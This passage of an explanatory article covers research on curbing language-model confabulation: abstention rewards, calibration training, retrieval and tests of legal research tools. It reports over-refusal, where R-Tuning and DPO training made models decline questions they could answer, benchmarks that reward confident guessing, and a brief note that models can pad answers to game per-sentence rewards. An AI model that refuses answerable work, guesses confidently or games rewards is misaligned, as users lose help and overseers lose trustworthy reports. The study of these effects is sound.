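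Factuality training can appear to make a model more accurate when it only makes its answers shorter. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only four points when its answers became five times longer, much less than most of the gains reported for factuality training. The decline could be steeper in the small models that these studies trained, since they have fewer reliable facts to draw on. Comparing models at equal length would show how much of each gain comes from brevity.

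If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, and the 500-word biography includes everything in the 100-word one, the same figures imply that about 89.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words are supported. Cutting the long version down to the short one would therefore remove between eight and nine supported claims for every unsupported one.

### Rewarding coverage

Rewarding a model for each true claim encourages padding, while penalizing false claims encourages short answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, take another approach and write a checklist in advance of the facts a good answer to each training question should contain. They have the pretrained model answer the question eight times, extract the claims, and keep those that Wikipedia supports, leaving out duplicates and minor points. The checklist contains only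 facts the model has already stated, so training doesn't push the model to state things it doesn't know.

The reward has three main parts. The first is the share of all checklist items that the answer gets right. The second is the share it gets right among only the items it addresses. The third is the average truth score that a separate model gives to all of the answer's claims. In an answer about Leon Wildes, irrelevant facts about immigration law would not raise either checklist score, but they could still raise the average truth score. An additional penalty discourages very long answers.

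Li and colleagues varied the weights while training the pretrained Qwen2.5 14B. The recall and precision in the table come from a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and the win rate against the starting model comes from a set of questions on general topics.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.66 | 0.44 | |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% |
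| Truth score only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% |

Rewarding the truth score alone gave by far the highest precision but nearly halved recall, and the judge preferred the starting model's answers. Rewarding the checklist alone did not improve precision. Using both raised precision by about 12 points without reducing recall. The very high win rates are less impressive because the starting model was a pretrained model with only a few examples in its prompt to show it how to answer.

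The chat version of the same model is a more realistic case. On general topics, training with both rewards increased its recall from 0.41 to 0.69 but its precision only from 0.79 to 0.81. On a harder set, recall rose from 0.19 to 0.29 and precision from 0.39 to 0.40. The chat model became much more informative but only slightly more accurate, so most of the benefit came from stating facts it already had.

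The checklist depends on what the pretrained model can generate, so it can omit information that the user wanted. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares a reward for having no unsupported sentences with rewards that also use a rubric, which lists the information that the user asked for. Unlike a general measure of detail, a rubric gives no credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the request.

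## Training a model to say it does not know

A model can leave doubtful claims out of a long answer and still give a useful one. When the question asks for a single fact, such as someone's birthday, a model that is unsure has to guess or decline. Whether it learns to decline depends on how training and testing score each kind of reply.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-c$. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

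$$q - c(1-q) = (1+c)\,q - c$$

This is better than the 0 for abstaining when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty $c$ | Answering pays above | Expected score, 60% chance of being right | Expected score, random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing a random date scores better on average than saying "I don't know", but with a penalty of 3 points, a model should sometimes decline to answer even when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

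Some researchers fix the score for an error at −1 and vary the reward $r$ for abstaining. If an answer has probability $q$ of being correct, answering has the higher expected score when $q - (1-q) > r$, or $q > (1+r)/2$. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining sets the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3 for errors when abstaining scores 0.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests cause confabulation to persist after fine-tuning, and the first row of the table is the core of their argument. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and nine of them gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so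 a made-up answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods. A method that replaces many errors with abstentions will look worse on these benchmarks if it also replaces a few correct answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing benchmarks. For example, the prompt could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE, have similar rules. How often a model should decline to answer depends on the penalty, so no single model can score best under every penalty unless it is told which one applies. Kalai and colleagues also want the change made in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the well-known scores still reward guessing.

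*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature* in 2026, includes an experiment on SimpleQA. Four models answered each question twice, checked whether their two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For GPT-5, this check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and correct ones from 49% to 42%. That lowered its accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, each model used the check to pick the better of its two answers.

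The experiment shows that new scoring rules would stop penalizing such a method, but it can't show that developers would respond by training more cautious models. It also shows that telling a model the penalty is not enough to make it cautious. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

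Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A test that states one measures how well a model follows the rule, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead applies an undisclosed penalty of 4 when scoring products that answer from a collection of documents, to measure how readily they abstain as sold.

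Telling a model that errors will be penalized can also make it too cautious. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models pairs of mechanics problems, one valid and one flawed, and told them that they would lose 9 points for an error. With this warning, the models rejected more of the flawed problems about disks, but some also rejected more valid problems. The prompt also mentioned that they could decline, which may account for part of the effect.

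### How ordinary reinforcement learning suppresses refusals

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so wrong answers again carry no penalty. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this affects refusals. They trained four open models on competition mathematics, with an instruction in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

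The test used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn solvable problems into unsolvable ones. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver is given the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no unique solution. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Each of the four models refused at most 2% of the unsolvable problems after this training, and some refusal rates had fallen by more than 80%.

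Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward.

| Model | Unsolvable mathematics refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, ordinary training | 2% | 9% | 90% | 57% |
| The same with 10% unsolvable | 90% | 99% | 85% | 50% |
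| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary training | 0% | 1% | 83% | 15% |
| The same with 10% unsolvable | 75% | 70% | 79% | 12% |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AMC 2023 has only 40 competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to refuse only 1% of the unsolvable mathematics problems.

Refusals generalized from mathematics to factual questions such as where all aliens are located. But nobody can answer those questions, and recognizing that is different from knowing that one has forgotten a birthday. The answerable test questions were all mathematical, so the results don't show how often the trained models would refuse ordinary factual questions.

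### R-Tuning and TruthRL

R-Tuning, a method from 2023, teaches abstention through supervised fine-tuning. The developer finds out which training questions the model can't answer, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and trains the model on the whole set. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was correct.

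TruthRL uses online reinforcement learning with three reward values: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Suppose GRPO samples only a wrong answer and an "I don't know" for some question. If both score −1, training can't favor either. With TruthRL's reward, the abstention scores above the average of the two, so it becomes more likely. When correct answers outnumber wrong ones among the samples, the average reward is above 0 and training discourages abstention.

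Wei and colleagues trained two models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four sets. The table's last column shows the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 25% |
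| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 21% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
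| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

R-Tuning made Llama abstain three times as often, but the answers it still gave were no more reliable than before, because it withheld correct and wrong answers in about equal proportion. With TruthRL, the model abstained about as often as with R-Tuning but gave 11 points more correct answers, so it was much better at choosing when to abstain.

Neither method taught the models new facts here. With TruthRL, both models gave slightly fewer correct answers, and they made fewer errors only because they abstained more often. The right-or-wrong reward raised correct answers by about five points but almost eliminated abstention.

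When the prompts included retrieved documents, TruthRL raised Llama's correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. Abstentions rose by about 29 points, so they still account for most of the drop in wrong answers.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

Over-refusal is abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. It is easy to miss in a test of obscure facts, where most abstentions are justified. Wei and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, which Llama could mostly solve.

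| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

R-Tuning more than halved the errors but made the model nearly useless on this test. Supervised fine-tuning on short factual answers may cause some of this damage in general, because fine-tuning on the original answers also lowered accuracy, to 16.3%. That model gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

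Preference training can cause over-refusal too. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on pairs that preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer. On a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the model's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with at least 87% for the other methods they tried.

### Choosing the reward for abstention

The threshold rule predicts that raising the reward for abstaining will at first remove errors, then increasingly remove correct answers too. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested four rewards for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, where a correct answer earned 1 and an error earned −1. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

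| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The rule explains much of this pattern. Each question had four options besides "I don't know", so a random guess was right 25% of the time, and a reward of −0.5 for abstaining gave the models no reason to abstain. Granite was right on a little under half of the questions. If it couldn't tell which questions it would get right, its best strategy was to answer everything at a threshold of 37.5% and nothing at 50%, and it came fairly close to doing that.

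Qwen answered more questions correctly than Granite and changed more gradually. At the highest reward, its rates of correct answers and errors both fell by about 17 points. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's collapse is far too large to be chance.

On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, its errors fell from 54% to 34% only because its correct answers rose from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues then introduced abstention through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model was correct on 35% of questions, wrong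 on 26% and abstained on 39%. An R-Tuning version with the same reward did worse, at 21% correct and 34% wrong, perhaps because it already abstained in about 60% of its replies before reinforcement learning. Raising the reward to 0 in that version produced 2% correct answers, 2% wrong answers and 96% abstentions.

Wei and colleagues varied the same reward for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents. The last two columns show the model's score if each error subtracts 1 or 3 points.

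| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, $c = 1$ | Score, $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They recommend a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining, but their measure of truthfulness subtracts errors from correct answers with equal weight, as the reward does. If an error subtracts 3 points instead of 1, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores best, as the threshold rule predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven errors for every correct answer lost, while raising it from 0 to 0.5 lost more correct answers than it removed errors. The right reward depends on how harmful an error is, which will differ between a trivia game and a hospital.

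Pan and colleagues adjusted the incentive to abstain to the difficulty of each question. Their method adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the training signal for abstaining, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of the model's attempts at the question that are correct. This term is 0.6 when one of five answers is correct and −0.6 when four are. They added it after GRPO had compared the rewards, because changing the reward itself weakened the signal for rare correct answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

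The benefit over TruthRL's fixed reward was small. The new method did better on 17 of 31 test sets by a measure that penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions, and each result came from a single training run.

### Stating confidence instead of abstaining

A model could instead give its best answer along with a probability that it is right, and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method named RLCR. Its reward is

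$$R = y - (s - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2qs - s^2$. This is highest at $s = q$, where it equals $q^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chances honestly. For an answer with a 30% chance, claiming 90% confidence has an expected reward of −0.27, and admitting to 30% has one of 0.09.

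The reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a user with a threshold $t$ accepts an answer only if its stated confidence is higher, gaining $1-t$ from a correct answer and losing $t$ from a wrong one. These are the scores from the threshold rule, scaled down by $1-t$. Adding up the results over all thresholds gives

$$\int_0^s (y - t)\,dt = ys - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

which is exactly half of RLCR's reward. Training with it is like training for users with every possible tolerance for error at once.

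Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model never abstained. It answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But its calibration improved. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. On six other sets of questions, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

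A calibrated model can still be wrong very often. As the *Nature* paper points out, a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. RLCR reduces the harm from errors only if the user or a program discards low-confidence answers.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trained a model to state its confidence, using rewards based on a range of thresholds. On a hard mathematics test, the trained model was more accurate when it stated higher confidence. The same was true of GPT-5 and o4-mini, but other leading models of the time were about equally accurate whatever confidence they stated.

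### One model for every threshold

The evaluation that Kalai and colleagues propose requires a model to adjust to the threshold in its prompt. An earlier attempt to train such a model with GRPO failed, and the model made about as many errors whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to a division in GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

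If two of eight answers are correct and six are wrong, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of 1 and −1, and a penalty of 9 gives rewards of 1 and −9. After the division, each correct answer gets a signal of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It has some effect only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

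Leaving out the division fixes this, but very large penalties then dominate training. The method therefore also multiplies all the rewards for a target $p$ by $(1-p)^b$, with $b$ rising from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which choice has the highest expected reward.

As the accuracy target in its prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49% over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target. Out of all questions, that means wrong answers fell from about 26% to 10% and correct answers fell from about 55% to 41%.

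The results were much worse for obscure facts. A 30-billion-parameter version answered only 8.3% of SimpleQA Verified correctly when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, its accuracy fell short of the targets by 0.368 on average, barely better than the 0.375 shortfall of a model that was right 8.3% of the time at every target. It abstained often, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable than those it withheld. It did better on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in many fields, where its shortfall was 0.209, compared with about 0.28 if it had abstained at random.

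As He and colleagues note, a model that lacks nearly all the facts in a test has few correct answers to pick out. But a model that could detect which facts it lacked would decline almost every question at a high target. This model would have scored better on SimpleQA Verified by always abstaining.

### Released models

In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini without giving more correct answers, which suggests that the newer model had mainly learned to abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests this more directly by comparing GPT-5-mini with o4-mini on the original questions, and again with an instruction to always make a best guess.

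| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, original question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, original question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models had to guess, they performed almost equally well. The newer model therefore had at most slightly more knowledge, and its lower error rate came almost entirely from abstaining. It abstained mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. Compared with guessing, abstaining reduced its correct answers by about 6 points and its errors by 56 points.

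The same paper tested larger models in February 2026, with and without the check that compares two answers. The error and abstention rates in this table are calculated from the paper's scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | With the check: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42 / 14 / 44 |
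| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34 / 20 / 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar error rates for different reasons. Gemini answered nearly every question and got far more of them right, while Claude declined to answer a third. The check reduced Gemini's errors by two-thirds, which suggests that Gemini could have avoided many of them if its training had rewarded abstention more.

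The website Live in the Future lists AA-Omniscience results for some slightly newer models. It gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all questions. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined about 6%. The site gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with accuracies of roughly 57% for both. Claude would then have been wrong on about 15% of questions and Gemini on about 22%, and the three models would differ almost entirely in how often they declined to answer. The accuracies for Claude and Gemini are only approximate, so this is weak evidence.

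Among larger models, more of the reduction in errors over time came from knowledge. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 scored 11 percentage points higher in correct answers than GPT-4o had in 2024, and its abstention rate was 6 points higher. About two-thirds of its reduction in errors therefore came from correct answers, whether through more stored facts or better recall. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than Claude 3.5 Sonnet while abstaining slightly less often, so its whole improvement came from answering more questions correctly.

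## Retrieval and training models to use sources

Rewards cannot teach a model a fact it never saw in training, such as a person's birthday, but a search might find it. In retrieval, a program fetches documents and places them in the model's input, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Some companies have marketed this as a way to eliminate confabulation. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI, its research tool for lawyers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that tool and two competitors, and the mistakes they collected show which steps between a question and a cited answer can introduce errors.

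### From a question to a cited answer

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 case from a federal court in Virginia. The case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion, and it isn't notable.

A retrieval system starts by turning the question into a search query, and it may search for the wrong thing. One test question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, and the tool needed to work that out before it searched.

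The system then ranks documents against the query. One common method turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and favors passages whose vectors line up with the query's. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, give the rule as

$$p(\text{passage} \mid \text{query}) \propto \exp\big(\text{embed}(\text{passage}) \cdot \text{embed}(\text{query})\big)$$

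This measures only similarity. The order in *Luther v. Locke* probably ranked highly for a question about a Judge Luther because the plaintiff's name is William Luther and the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words.

Next, the system selects a few of the top documents. A document can seem relevant and still not apply, for instance because a later court has overruled it. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court.

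Text from the selected documents then goes into the model's input, often cut to fit, and it may not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if one can give a plausible answer from the information in it, even if that information is false. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes it sufficient.

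The model writes its answer from both the documents and what it learned in training, which can conflict. Ask Practical Law AI presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion cases as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022 and all three articles the tool cited discuss the change. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow a rule that was common in its training data instead of the documents in its input. An answer can also go beyond what its source supports. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the other Thomson Reuters tool, wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*, but the source passage only described what the defendant had announced.

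In the last step, citation, the Wilgarten answer links to a real case that doesn't support it. The link is "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case exists. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open the source and understand it to notice the error.

Small error rates add up over six steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would work only 74% of the time.

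### WebGPT and GopherCite

In 2021 and 2022, developers fine-tuned two of the first systems that search for sources and quote them. OpenAI's WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. It can search Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the question and its saved quotations.

Nakano and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 sessions in which people answered questions with the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest.

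Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures measure preference, not accuracy. Nakano and colleagues did not count confabulations directly, because their raters found subtle ones hard to spot. They report that the remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

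DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), used a simpler search method: it sent each question to Google unchanged and gave the model long stretches of the resulting pages. The model wrote a claim followed by a quotation. A constraint on its output forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so the model could not invent quotations, though it could still choose irrelevant or misleading ones.

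Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. The table gives the share of answers that passed both tests.

| GopherCite version | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
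| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5% on the short questions. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions where its answers had the lowest predicted scores, its best results rose to about 90% on the short questions and 80% on the others. The two tests had only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of six to eight points. Reinforcement learning improved the first answer but may have made the best of 64 sampled answers worse on short questions. Menick and colleagues suspect that it made the samples less varied, leaving fewer good ones to choose from.

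GopherCite's answers could also be supported by a source without being true. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. The original Gopher model, which did not use search, was truthful on 31.0%. One question was what drinking Red Bull gives you, and GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

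WebGPT did much better on the same test, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credit its tendency to use reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from their instructions to raters. But it sometimes used unreliable pages, and one of its answers included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Both teams also warn that this kind of training can lead a model to pick one-sided evidence that raters find convincing.

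### Rewarding faithfulness to a source

In these two systems, people judged whether the sources supported the answers. Newer methods use a program instead, which can check every sentence during online reinforcement learning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied text.

They found the reasoning was much less faithful than the answers. On questions about news articles, 67% of the answers from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters were faithful to the article, but only 6% of its responses had reasoning that was faithful in every sentence. As Li and Ng had pointed out, rewarding only the final answer doesn't penalize unfaithful sentences in the reasoning.

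Their method, FaithRL, gives each sentence of the reasoning 1 point if the text supports it and −1 if not, provided the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, every part of the response gets the same low reward. To direct the correction at the place where the reasoning went wrong, the method also cuts the reasoning just before the first unfaithful sentence and has the model write a new ending from there. If the original response earns 0 and the new one earns 1, the opening they share gets the average, 0.5, while the abandoned ending gets −0.5 and the new ending gets 0.5.

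The table shows averages over five sets of questions for the same DeepSeek model. Accuracy here measures how closely an answer's words match a reference answer.

| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.7% | 47.3 |
| GRPO, reward for the final answer | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Li and Ng's method | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

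Ordinary GRPO made the answers more faithful but less accurate, which is possible because a sentence can agree with the text without answering the question. FaithRL improved both. But a model can exploit a per-sentence reward by padding its answers, and Nie and colleagues added a penalty based on information gain to discourage reward hacking.

None of these rewards checks whether the text itself is true, so they also train a model to repeat a document's mistakes.

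### When the documents don't contain the answer

Menick and colleagues included the source of the target quotation among the documents in every training example. GopherCite was therefore never trained on a failed search, which may help explain why it almost always gave a definite answer. One remedy is to mix irrelevant documents into the training data. Joren and colleagues describe a 2024 method, Ret-Robust, that uses a separate model to classify documents by relevance and then trains on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones.

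If the target answer is a fact the model has already learned, training with an irrelevant document can teach it to ignore the document and rely on memory. If the fact is unfamiliar, the model may learn to guess, as it may in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Joren and colleagues measured how models behave in this situation. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the supplied documents were sufficient for each question, after finding that its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the examples in Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

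Adding documents improved accuracy overall but made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents contained answers to many of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, all the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

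Models that abstained whenever the documents fell short would withhold many correct answers. The larger models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, through their own knowledge, partial clues or lucky guesses. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the models still answered.

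They had less success with fine-tuning. They replaced some target answers with "I don't know". In one version, they did this only where the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but still confabulated more often than they abstained. TruthRL's reward, also tested with retrieved documents, was more successful, mainly because it made models abstain more often.

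### Learning when to search

WebGPT learned what to search for and when to stop, but it always had to collect at least one quotation before answering. Joren and colleagues cite Self-RAG, a 2023 method that trains a model to retrieve documents only when it needs them and to criticize its own output.

The scoring rule for guessing, with 1 point for a correct answer and $-c$ for an error, extends to this decision if each search costs $k$. Let $q_m$ be the chance that an answer from memory is right, and $q_d$ the chance with documents. Leaving abstention aside, searching pays when

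$$(1+c)(q_d - q_m) > k$$

If a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 93% but lowers the score by 0.1, it isn't worthwhile with an error penalty of 1, because the gain from better accuracy is only 0.06. With a penalty of 3, that gain is 0.12, so the search is worthwhile. Confabulation can return under this rule if the model overestimates $q_m$, because it will then skip the search when it is confidently wrong.

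### Legal research tools in practice

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they couldn't choose questions that the tools failed. The questions covered general research, law that varies by place or time, false premises, and simple facts about cases. The researchers ran them between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

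The right-hand columns show how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations. One answer could have several causes.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search | Inapplicable source | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

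Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from failing to find the right documents, while Westlaw's tool mostly misinterpreted the documents it found. In several cases, Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what a court had decided. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make an error.

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The comparison somewhat favors the legal tools, because GPT-4 was prompted not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Ask Practical Law AI's error rate is also low in large part because it left questions incomplete. When it and Westlaw's tool answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

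The questions were deliberately hard, so these are not error rates for everyday legal work. The products have also changed, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the results to current versions. The study still refutes the claim that retrieval had eliminated the problem by 2024.

### Assistants answering questions about the news

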